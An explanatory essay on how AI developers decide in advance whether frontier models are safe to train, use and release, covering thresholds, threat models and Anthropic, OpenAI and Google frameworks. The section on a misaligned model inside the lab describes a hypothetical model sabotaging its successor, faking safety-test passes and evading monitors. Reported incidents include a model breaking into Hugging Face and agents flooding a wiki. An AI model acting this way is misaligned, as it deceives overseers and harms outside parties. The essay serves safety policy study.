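# Deciding in advance when a powerful AI system is safe enough to train, use and deploy

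## The decisions a developer has to plan for

Companies that build the most capable AI systems have begun to write down, before a system exists, how they will judge whether it is safe enough to train, use and release. They usually do this in a frontier safety framework, a developer's published rules for finding, judging and reducing the most severe risks of its frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The bar for "severe" is high. Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, limited its first framework to disasters directly caused by an AI model, on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

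Much of this planning is for transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by automating most research. The term comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a similar short definition, then a longer one because the short one left so much to judgement. Under the longer definition, AI is transformative if it can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that brings about such a change. It also counts if it can do, at similar cost, the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or if it is itself the main driver of the change, as a surveillance technology might be. Because the definition depends on AI's effect on the world, a system that was brilliant at research but poor at much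 else could meet it without being an "artificial general intelligence", which is usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

### Why decide before the system exists

A safety rule is harder to bend if the company writes it before anyone knows which product it might delay. Once the system is built, the company has spent the money, and each week of delay costs revenue and gives rivals time. The people reading the test results may well have built the model, or work with those who did, and they will be tempted to read an ambiguous result as a pass.

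Some mistakes also cannot be undone. A model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. Once a thief has copied the weights, or the developer has published them, nobody can recall the copies.

New models are also hard to predict. At the British government's AI summit in 2023, Anthropic compared AI development to a car industry in which each new model might gain a dangerous power, such as firing a rocket boost. And safeguards take time to build. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an early statement of the approach, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which points out that a developer who has named the dangers in advance knows which protections to work on first.

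The drawback is that early rules may be bad. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Anthropic dealt with this in 2023 by defining safeguards only for its current models and the next level of danger. It promised to define each further level before reaching the one below it, and admitted that this meant "building the airplane while flying it".

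### Five decisions

The question "is it safe enough?" comes up several times in the life of one model, and the answer can differ each time.

1. Whether to start a training run, or continue one. Some danger comes from merely possessing a model, since someone could steal it or it could escape its developer's control. Anthropic called these containment risks, as opposed to the deployment risks that come from use. In August 2026 the maker of ChatGPT took a decision of this kind. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models meant for release. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended.
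2. Whether to use the model inside the company. Internal deployment puts the model in the hands of staff, often with access to code and internal systems. A developer that cannot stop its model from helping with biological weapons should not deploy it even internally, in METR's view.
3. Whether to give the model computing power to do AI research. This is a kind of internal use, but it deserves its own decision because the model would then be helping to build its successors. METR thought in 2023 that AI able to automate such research might need protections far beyond anything available, and that a developer might have to pause indefinitely until they existed.
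4. Whether to release the model, and to whom. A company can begin with a few vetted customers and widen access later. As long as the model runs on its own servers, it can also tighten the filters or withdraw the model altogether.
5. Whether to publish the weights. Anyone can then run the model and alter it, which includes removing its safeguards. The developer cannot reverse this decision.

Developers do not hold all five decisions to the same standard. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The earlier decisions have recently become more pressing. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026)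 that risks now emerge during development itself.

### One model, from threat model to monitoring

Most developers go through roughly the same steps for each decision, though they name them differently. The example below shows how the steps connect. It uses invented figures and an imaginary model, Heron, which its maker wants to offer to the public.

The developer starts with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a system could lead to a given harm and through whom. In Heron's case, a person with basic scientific training and no laboratory expertise uses the model as a tutor, learns to make a known pathogen, and releases it. METR had this kind of danger in mind, where only people with enough expertise could cause the harm today, but a model might make that expertise widely available.

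Next the maker sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or work on it must stop. Heron's maker writes that if the model helps novices substantially more than search engines and textbooks do, it will not release the model without strong protection against misuse. This kind of promise is called an if-then commitment. The maker can also record its expectations before training begins. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists details such a record might include, such as how much computing power training will use, whether the training data contain biological sequences, how capable the maker expects the model to be, and how it will watch for risks during training.

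Heron's testers then recruit novices, give half of them the model and the other half ordinary search tools, and set both groups harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. Suppose that 25% of the Heron group succeed, against 10% of the others. The gap of 15 percentage points is the model's uplift. This figure means little unless the testers have tried hard to draw out the most the model can do (elicitation), because a determined attacker will do the same. Heron's maker thinks a gap of 30 points would be dangerous, and it set its warning level at 10 to leave a safety buffer. Heron has passed the warning level, so the maker must act as if the model had reached the 30-point threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several real companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking such weapons.

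A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm. For a model like Heron, METR asked for restrictions reliable enough that no user, inside or outside the company, could get help with a biological weapon, and security good enough that nobody could steal the weights and so escape the restrictions. Heron's maker trains the model to refuse, adds filters that scan conversations, and hardens its servers.

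The maker then estimates the remaining risk. It judges that without safeguards Heron would create a 1 in 500 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack, beyond the risk in a world without AI. Its testers find that the safeguards stop 19 of every 20 attempts at misuse. If real attackers do no better than the testers, the remaining chance is 1/500 × 1/20, or 1 in 10,000 per year.

Someone then has to accept that risk or refuse it. Heron's maker has set its limit at 1 in 50,000, which Heron exceeds. The company can improve the safeguards until they stop 99 attempts in 100, which would just meet the limit. Instead, it can offer the model only to vetted institutions or hold it back. Who makes this decision also matters. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*,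 the group then assesses the remaining risk and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the group, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

Heron's maker improves the safeguards and releases the model. It then has to monitor whether the estimate still holds. If, six months later, a user finds a way of phrasing requests that gets past the filters one time in five, the figure of 99 in 100 is wrong, and the maker has to make the decision again.

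### Which threshold, and whose risk?

Heron ran into two limits. The capability threshold concerned what the model can do, which tests can measure fairly directly. The limit of 1 in 50,000 was a risk threshold, the greatest probability or expected amount of harm that a decision-maker will accept. A risk threshold is closer to what people care about, but to apply it, the maker had to guess how many people would attempt an attack and how many would succeed, which no test of the model can measure. In practice, developers more often use capability thresholds, usually as a stand-in for a level of risk that they do not put into numbers.

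Heron's inherent risk, the risk it would pose without safeguards, is 1 in 500. Its residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, is 1 in 10,000 when it runs behind filters on the company's servers. Residual risk depends on which of the five decisions the developer is making. If the developer published Heron's weights, for example, people could remove the safeguards, and the residual risk would rise towards 1 in 500.

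A developer also has to decide what to compare a model with. Suppose a rival has already released a model that gives the same help with weaker filters. Most people who might misuse Heron would use the rival's model if Heron did not exist. Heron's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other available systems already pose, might be only 1 in 60,000. That is within the developer's limit, even though Heron's absolute risk is five times the limit.

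A good argument for the marginal measure is that holding Heron back would protect hardly anyone, and the public would lose whatever good it does. But if every company reasons this way, the risks add up. If ten developers in turn each add 1 in 60,000, each stays within the limit, yet together they add about 1 in 6,000. In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would measure risk against a baseline that leaves out other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom", though it might relax its safeguards if society's defences improved. OpenAI similarly compares its models with the tools available in 2021 when it assesses biological and chemical weapons risks.

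### How the practice began

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea of a "responsible scaling policy" with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. It asked developers to state which capabilities would be too dangerous to handle with their current protections, which protections they would then need, how they would test for warning signs, whether they would pause if the protections were not ready, and how outsiders could check all this. METR hoped the scheme would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would stop only if tests found a danger. It did not expect voluntary promises to be enough, and presented them as practice for regulation. It also accepted that a developer that thought its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous might in some circumstances continue, provided it said openly that its own work was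 no longer safe.

Anthropic was the first major company to adopt such a policy, on 19 September 2023, and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it was able to build stronger models but not yet able to meet its own safety requirements.

Governments took up the idea the following spring. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories from those regions, including Zhipu.ai of China. The text archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) uses most of the distinctions above. Signatories promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would set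 thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and go ahead only if residual risk stayed below them. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all. Each company was to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in early 2025. The commitments were voluntary, and each company could set its own thresholds, based on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which a model is used.

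Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) counted twelve published frameworks, ten from the original sixteen signatories and two from Magic and NVIDIA. (Samsung, another of the sixteen, has published a narrower framework for AI that runs on its devices.) All twelve companies described safeguards for deployment. Nine used capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting deployment, and eight did so for halting development.

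A developer can have a framework that is still weak. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks, but judged that these had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Parts of the practice are also becoming law, and OpenAI (2026) has published a second framework to show how it meets California and European Union rules.

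Few people in this debate object to the sequence Heron went through, but they disagree about which step should settle the matter and who should take it. Supporters of fixed commitments want developers to commit in advance to a set of safeguards, or to stopping, for each dangerous capability. Those who favour numerical limits want developers to state the most risk they will accept, as a probability or an expected amount of harm, and show that they stay below it. Advocates of safety cases would require, at each decision, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Others think the science moves too fast for rules like these, and would rely on regular public risk reports and the developer's judgement, which may take account of what competitors are doing. The last group doubts that any company should judge its own product, and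 wants governments or independent bodies to set the limits and check that developers keep to them.

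## How threat models are built

Heron's threat model was that a novice would use the AI model as a tutor, make a known pathogen and release it. The testers therefore recruited novices rather than trained virologists, and the company focused on filters and server security. If the threat model had described the wrong danger, the company could have carried out every later step well and still missed the real one.

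Developers reach such a sentence by roughly this procedure:

1. List the ways the system could do harm, drawing on experts, past incidents and published catalogues of risks.
2. Keep the harms that are severe enough to plan for.
3. Name the actor for each harm, who might be a terrorist, a state, an employee or the model itself.
4. Break the route to the harm into steps.
5. Find the step where most such actors now fail.
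6. Ask what ability in a model would get them past it. That ability becomes the capability threshold.

Engineers in older industries have long had methods for listing harms and tracing how they could come about. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes several. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through a design part by part with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less", and asks what would happen if, say, a pipe carried no coolant. In a fishbone diagram, the team works backwards from an accident, writing it at the fish's head and drawing its possible causes as the bones.

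Google DeepMind also works backwards from the harm. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm. They then define a "critical capability level" as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause harm by such a path. Suppose a path requires planning, buying supplies and laboratory skill, and the actor can already do the first two. The minimal set is then laboratory skill. A model that is good at helping with laboratory work reaches the level even if it is mediocre at everything else, while writing brilliantly about chemistry is not enough.

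The list of required abilities has to be minimal because a model could become dangerous before it gained any unnecessary ones on the list, and the warning would then come too late. If a model reaches none of the levels, Google treats its risk as acceptable, reasoning that it lacks the abilities needed to contribute much to a severe harm. The model could still have such abilities if Google's list of paths to harm is incomplete.

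### Choosing which harms to plan for

OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if it meets five criteria. The danger must be plausible, meaning that someone can trace a causal path from the model to the harm. It must be measurable, so that testers can build evaluations that follow it closely. It must be severe, by almost the same figures that Anthropic used in 2023. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused the same outcome at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must either be immediate or be impossible to remedy.

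Three categories met the criteria in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not fit the definition of severe harm and seemed to need remedies from society at large. Google still has a critical level for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory.

OpenAI also moved nuclear weapons to a lower tier of "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. It cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, and said that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. The second reason shows an awkward feature of the criteria, since being hard to measure doesn't make a danger smaller. In OpenAI's defence, a threshold that nobody can measure would never trigger anything, and OpenAI still studies the dangers in the lower tier.

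Which threats a developer models depends largely on how severe a harm must be to count. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the company's bar in stronger terms than before, reserving "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Cyberattacks are not among its four threat models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found this odd. He understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought that a developer has to deal with them in practice. Anthropic replies in general terms that it handles other risks through other policies. Still, the omission looks harder to defend since 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the company's "Critical" cyber level. With the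 right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

Slow harms are another difficulty. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps six risks step by step from hazard to harm, including a gradual loss of human control. Such a loss might consist of many small changes, each reversible at the time. It would meet OpenAI's fifth criterion only once someone could show that the whole process could no longer be remedied.

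### Anthropic's four threat models

Anthropic sets out four thresholds. Put in terms of the procedure above, they look like this:

| Threat model | Who could cause the harm | What holds them back now | What would remove the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Lack of specialist skill | A model that significantly helps them make or obtain such a weapon and use it |
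| New chemical or biological weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | The need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists | A model that can stand in for the specialist, from design to use |
| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | The model itself | Limited access to sensitive work and limited ability to act covertly | Heavy reliance on a model that has wide access and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge |
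| Automated research | Whoever controls the model, or the model itself | The pace at which the best human research teams work | A model that does these teams' work or speeds it up dramatically |

The two weapons thresholds differ because they involve different actors. A science graduate lacks skills that many professionals have, so a model that teaches well may be enough. The funded team already has those skills, so a model would add little unless it had skills that only a handful of people in the world have. Anthropic also recommends stronger protection against the team, which could spend months attacking the filters or trying to steal the weights.

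The threshold for misaligned systems depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. A developer could therefore cross it just by giving an existing model more access and checking its work less.

Anthropic worries about automated research mainly because AI that speeds up AI research could bring on all the other threats very quickly. It has found it hard to define a measurable threshold for this capability. METR, an outside reviewer, assessed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It objected that the threat model overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up in AI research before AI could do all of that research itself.

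### Misuse by a small group

Suppose three people with science degrees but no laboratory experience want to start an epidemic with a known pathogen. OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The group can probably manage ideation using public sources. It may be able to acquire the materials, though suppliers might refuse the order or report it. The remaining stages require hands-on work, and beginners often cannot tell why a procedure has failed.

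On this account, a model's ability to guide laboratory work is more worrying than its knowledge of facts. The model would have to diagnose a failure from a beginner's poor description and suggest what to try next. OpenAI's tests accordingly cover troubleshooting laboratory processes, as well as whether a model can use tools to order materials over the internet. A developer could then estimate a probability for each stage, as supporters of numerical limits want.

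For elicitation, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses and gives it the best supporting software available. It treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

The safeguards stand between the person and the model, as Heron's filters did. The threat model also helps determine how much security the weights need. Google recommends a middling level of security for its biological threshold because the people who would gain most from the model's help have modest resources and are unlikely to manage a sophisticated theft. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its security for this level did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a "universal jailbreak", a way of getting past the safeguards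 on almost any request, than through a stolen copy.

### A misaligned model inside the lab

Suppose Heron's maker uses Heron to help build its successor, Heron 2. Heron writes training code, sorts the training data, grades Heron 2's answers and drafts the summary of Heron 2's safety tests. Suppose also that Heron has an aim its maker never intended. It may have picked up the aim by accident in training, or an employee may have planted it.

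For this to end in disaster, several things have to happen in turn:

1. Heron gets work that affects Heron 2 or the evidence about it.
2. It recognises the opportunity.
3. It makes a change that serves its aim. It might remove the examples that would have trained the aim out of Heron 2, or record a failed safety test as a pass.
4. The staff and the monitoring software miss the change.
5. The company trusts Heron 2 and gives it more access than Heron had.

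A model that cannot plan and carry out the third step unnoticed will probably fail at it. Google looks for two abilities that would help a model succeed: "situational awareness", the ability to find and use relevant details of its setting, and "stealth", the ability to get round basic oversight. A model reaches Google's warning level when the company cannot rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control if it had no extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its Claude Mythos Preview model examines more specific abilities, including reasoning in ways observers cannot follow, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively.

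A test of misuse can take the motive for granted, because the three would-be terrorists already intend harm. Heron, however capable, would commit sabotage only if it had a motive of its own. Developers therefore look for evidence of a model's inclinations as well as its abilities, but evidence of inclinations is harder to trust. Testers who study misuse can usually assume that the model is not working against them. If Heron is misaligned, it might behave well only because it knows it is being tested, and it might have written part of the safety report. Anthropic recommends that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, assessors consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

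Most of the safeguards against the small group would do little against Heron. A filter on public conversations does not cover the company's own training code. Identity checks on customers do not help when the actor is the model, and Heron can do its damage even if nobody steals the weights. The company needs to limit what Heron can reach, have people review its code, and monitor its actions inside the firm. It also needs these safeguards earlier than those against the small group. Google requires a review of its safeguards against misuse before releasing a model to outsiders. For dangers from misalignment and automated research, it also requires a review before high-risk internal use.

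OpenAI draws the same distinction in the claims its staff can make for each kind of safeguard. Against malicious users, they might show that the model resists attempts to bypass its refusals, that monitors catch abuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Against a misaligned model, they might show that it cannot act on its own for long enough to cause harm, that it reliably follows instructions or human values, or that the system's design gives it no way to act.

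Developers first built threat models for misuse. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) note that Anthropic's policy had until then come into force mainly for misuse by people. They judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models of summer 2025 would contribute to a later catastrophe by acting on their own. In February and March 2026, METR ran a first joint exercise on the dangers of AI agents inside companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

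### What a threat model can miss

In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, the model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

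OpenAI had partly foreseen the general danger. In its 2025 framework, it warned that models able to get past sandboxes, the closed-off environments in which developers run untrusted code, could compromise its ability to track and reduce every other risk. But it misjudged where this would happen. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and on reinforcement learning runs for its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest work. Some other runs in which models used tools had no such monitoring.

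According to Ziosi and colleagues, many companies' frameworks focus on what a model can do and are less systematic about its affordances, meaning the tools and access that people give it, and about the setting in which it runs. Older techniques for finding hazards do not easily fill this gap because engineers designed them for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour. Published catalogues of AI risks can help a team notice risks it has missed, but the team may wrongly assume that the catalogues are complete.

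A second weakness comes from handling risks one at a time. In the examples of the three terrorists and the misaligned Heron, the harm comes from either people or the model. But an employee who secretly trains Heron to sabotage its successor would create a threat that involves both. Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 covers harm caused largely by the model's own actions and leaves aside threats that depend on people's deliberate wrongdoing. A narrow scope makes a report manageable, but someone else then has to cover the mixed cases.

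Separate categories can also tie a safeguard to the wrong trigger. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that only the cyber ability category in the 2025 framework triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that reaches the "High" level for speeding up AI research triggers only security controls, although it could be doing the kind of work that Heron did on Heron 2. OpenAI partly covers this gap by requiring its staff to report on safeguards against misalignment if a model is "High" in any category and can also carry out a long, harmful series of actions without human direction.

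Assessing each threat separately can miss dangerous combinations. A model might fall just short of the thresholds for both hacking and deception, yet be able to do serious damage by combining the two. Anthropic now requires each of its risk reports to include an overall assessment as well as one for each threat. Somebody therefore has the job of looking at combinations, though there is no standard method for doing it.

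### Looking for dangers that are not on the list

Testers can rely less on the list by searching for trouble without specifying in advance what it will look like. OpenAI has AI models read past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, where the user's settings allow it, and consider whether misaligned behavior by ChatGPT caused the change. The models then group their findings by theme. This can reveal problems that nobody wrote a test for, but only if they upset someone, so it would miss a model that quietly alters a training script.

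Records of real incidents are probably the best check on the threats a team imagines. After several incidents with a model built to work for long periods, OpenAI paused internal use of it and turned the failures into new tests. Changes that improved the model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely in real use. In September 2026 the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a set of rules for investigating and disclosing unexpected or concerning behaviour, along with six reports of such behaviour from the previous six months.

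Outsiders see that evidence only if somebody discloses it. Earlier the same month, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not made the episode public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Ziosi and colleagues point out that many public databases of AI incidents also rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that drew the most attention rather than the most likely or the worst ones. Most of the harms these plans are meant to prevent have never happened, so no database contains them. For such harms, Ziosi and colleagues discuss scenario exercises, in which people construct credible futures and trace their consequences, but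 they consider how to identify unprecedented events systematically an open problem.

Developers also promise to revise their lists. Google reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must state how it chose its threat models. Revisions can add dangers to the list or remove them. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had first chosen was dangerous enough to require them. At the same time, it added a threshold for AI research. These reviews are useful, but the Hugging Face incident happened between them.

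A developer can also adopt safeguards that work without predicting the route a threat will take. After the incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation with tools for models above a certain level of ability. The system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, whatever the task. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. Such monitoring could catch a misaligned Heron taking a route that nobody had written down, but it would not detect or stop a copy of the weights running on a thief's computers.

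## First view: fixed commitments tied to capability thresholds

Supporters of fixed commitments want a developer to turn its threat model into an if-then commitment before training begins, specifying both the dangerous capability (the "if") and the safeguard or stop that would follow (the "then"). Karnofsky argued for such commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that built on the approach METR described in 2023.

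### Why make the promise conditional

Suppose two directors of Heron's maker disagree about biological weapons. One thinks the company's next model could teach a novice to make one, while the other thinks no model will be able to for twenty years. They won't agree on whether to stop work today, but they can agree on what the company will do if a model passes a good test of that ability. The sceptic gives up little by agreeing to this commitment, because she expects the company will never have to act on it.

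An if-then commitment also delays most of the losses that a moratorium would impose from its first day, whether or not the danger is real. The company loses revenue and time only if it finds the capability. It still has to pay for tests before then, and it will face a long delay if it waits for a bad result before it starts building safeguards. But these burdens are small compared with the losses from stopping.

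If a company publishes a threshold, its employees, journalists and rivals can compare it with the test results and ask where the safeguard is, which they can't do with a pledge to "take safety seriously". The threshold also sets a deadline inside the company, which is useful because safety work needs several teams to cooperate and often conflicts with commercial priorities. Anthropic counts this "forcing function" as a past success of its policy.

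All this depends on the two directors reading the condition the same way. When a model scores close to the threshold, they may find that they never agreed on how much help to a novice counts as dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each tried to settle such questions in advance, in quite different ways.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on laboratory biosafety levels, which require stricter containment for more dangerous germs. In the 2023 policy, ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the language models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little help beyond what a search engine could. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it could act on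 its own to a limited degree. Anthropic planned to define ASL-4 later.

Each level came with a list of required safeguards, and the same label described both the model and the list. This was easy to explain but a poor fit for a model that was dangerous in only one respect. In version 2 of the policy, which took effect in October 2024, Anthropic used "capability thresholds" to describe what a model could do and "ASL" to refer only to a group of safeguards. The company could then match the safeguards to the particular ability that had raised concern.

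Version 2 also loosened both parts of the promise, the tests and the safeguards. Anthropic had originally specified its tests in advance. It now asked staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests might miss new risks or indicate danger too early. The best tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic replaced much of the technical detail about safeguards with standards to meet. A model open to the public had to withstand intensive red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards as an adversary would. For internal use or trusted customers, access controls and monitoring could be enough.

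In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. The company also withdrew its promise to define each level before reaching the one below, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups.

Two months later, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. This is about the best evidence for the design, since the company had built the safeguards before it needed them and used them while the evidence about the model was still ambiguous. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped using the levels to define future safeguards, and now uses the term only for protections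 already in place.

### Safety buffers and testing intervals

A test measures a model's capabilities only at the time of the test, and they can change as training continues. A developer therefore has to decide how often to test and how large a safety margin to leave below the dangerous level of capability. Anthropic's first policy gave a number for each, measured in effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for improvements in method. If a developer uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

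In 2023 Anthropic promised to test a model again whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements that come after the main training run, such as better tools. It aimed to set the warning level low enough that effective compute would have to grow another sixfold before the model became dangerous.

The buffer between the warning level and the danger point had to be larger than the interval between tests. Suppose a model would reach the warning level at 100 units of effective compute and become dangerous at 600. Testers examine it at 99 units and find nothing. The next test is due at 396 units, four times as much, and it shows that the model has passed the warning level. The company can still increase effective compute by about half before the model becomes dangerous. With only a threefold buffer, the model would become dangerous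 at 300 units, before the next test.

The time that leaves depends on the pace of progress. A footnote to Anthropic's current policy gives the example of ninefold growth in a year. At that rate, the company would have a little over two months between the alarm and the danger point. If AI research went twice as fast, it would have just over one. A buffer measured in compute therefore gives less warning when progress is faster, which is when a developer most needs it.

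A more basic difficulty is that setting a sixfold buffer requires predicting what a model with six times the effective compute will be able to do. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for confident predictions, and asked staff for informal estimates instead. It kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the three-month interval to six months, because teams had been running frequent tests rather than better ones. Both changes are reasonable, but an outsider can check a stated multiple more easily than an informal estimate.

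OpenAI has been less explicit about its margin. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the company treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, when the purpose of testing is to find an upper bound. A developer can get an upper bound by adding a conservative allowance to its test results for capabilities that better elicitation would reveal. OpenAI sets warning scores for its automated tests and says it takes the uncertainty into account, but does not state the size of the allowance.

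### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI calls a capability "High" if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it introduces a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a new threat comparable to the worst known agents, or if it can be connected to equipment and make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

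For AI research, a model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The signs of the Critical level are a research agent better than any human scientist, or a full generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months.

OpenAI first runs automated tests on every covered model, with warning scores fixed in advance. If the results are unclear, the internal leadership group that oversees the framework can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory trial or an independent evaluation. The group then weighs all the evidence, so a high score alone does not decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, staff list the ways the harm could occur in the planned release, choose a safeguard for each, and decide how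 to measure the safeguard and how well it must perform.

Under rules OpenAI published in April 2025, models with High capability need safeguards before release, and models with Critical capability also need them during development. OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models, and wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had.

That clause is clever because a company that doesn't know how to control a future system can't promise a particular safeguard. It can still promise not to go on until it has one, which makes not knowing how to control the system a reason to stop.

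### Google's tracked levels, critical levels and alerts

Google's critical capability levels concern severe harm. In April 2026 Google added "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe, and it applies a lighter version of the same process to them. An alert threshold is set slightly below a critical level to give warning that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment.

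Google's alerts serve the same purpose as Anthropic's buffer, though Google doesn't specify a multiple. Google says it may test more often or move the alerts if rapid progress makes the safety buffer inadequate. When a model sets off an alert, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If they conclude that the model is still far from that level and its risk is acceptable, they may reset the alert instead. Resetting makes sense when the test was easier than the real task, but a team under commercial pressure could also use it to avoid applying safeguards.

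A model that has reached one of these levels has to pass Google's safeguard review before release, and in some cases before high-risk internal use, such as automating AI research. It passes if Google finds that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. At the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, Google can also accept the risk if it thinks the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would lead to significant harm. Google does not require any such finding for further training.

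A critical level also calls for a safety case. Whenever a model reaches a level, Google must protect the weights, either to a recommended standard or to another it considers adequate. It can waive this requirement if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

Google decides what is "acceptable" by considering how well the safeguards work, how wide the release is, how often people have misused similar models, and what rival models already offer. It does not define the term numerically, and it concedes that some of the analysis is subjective. The thresholds therefore commit Google to a review but leave it wide discretion over the result.

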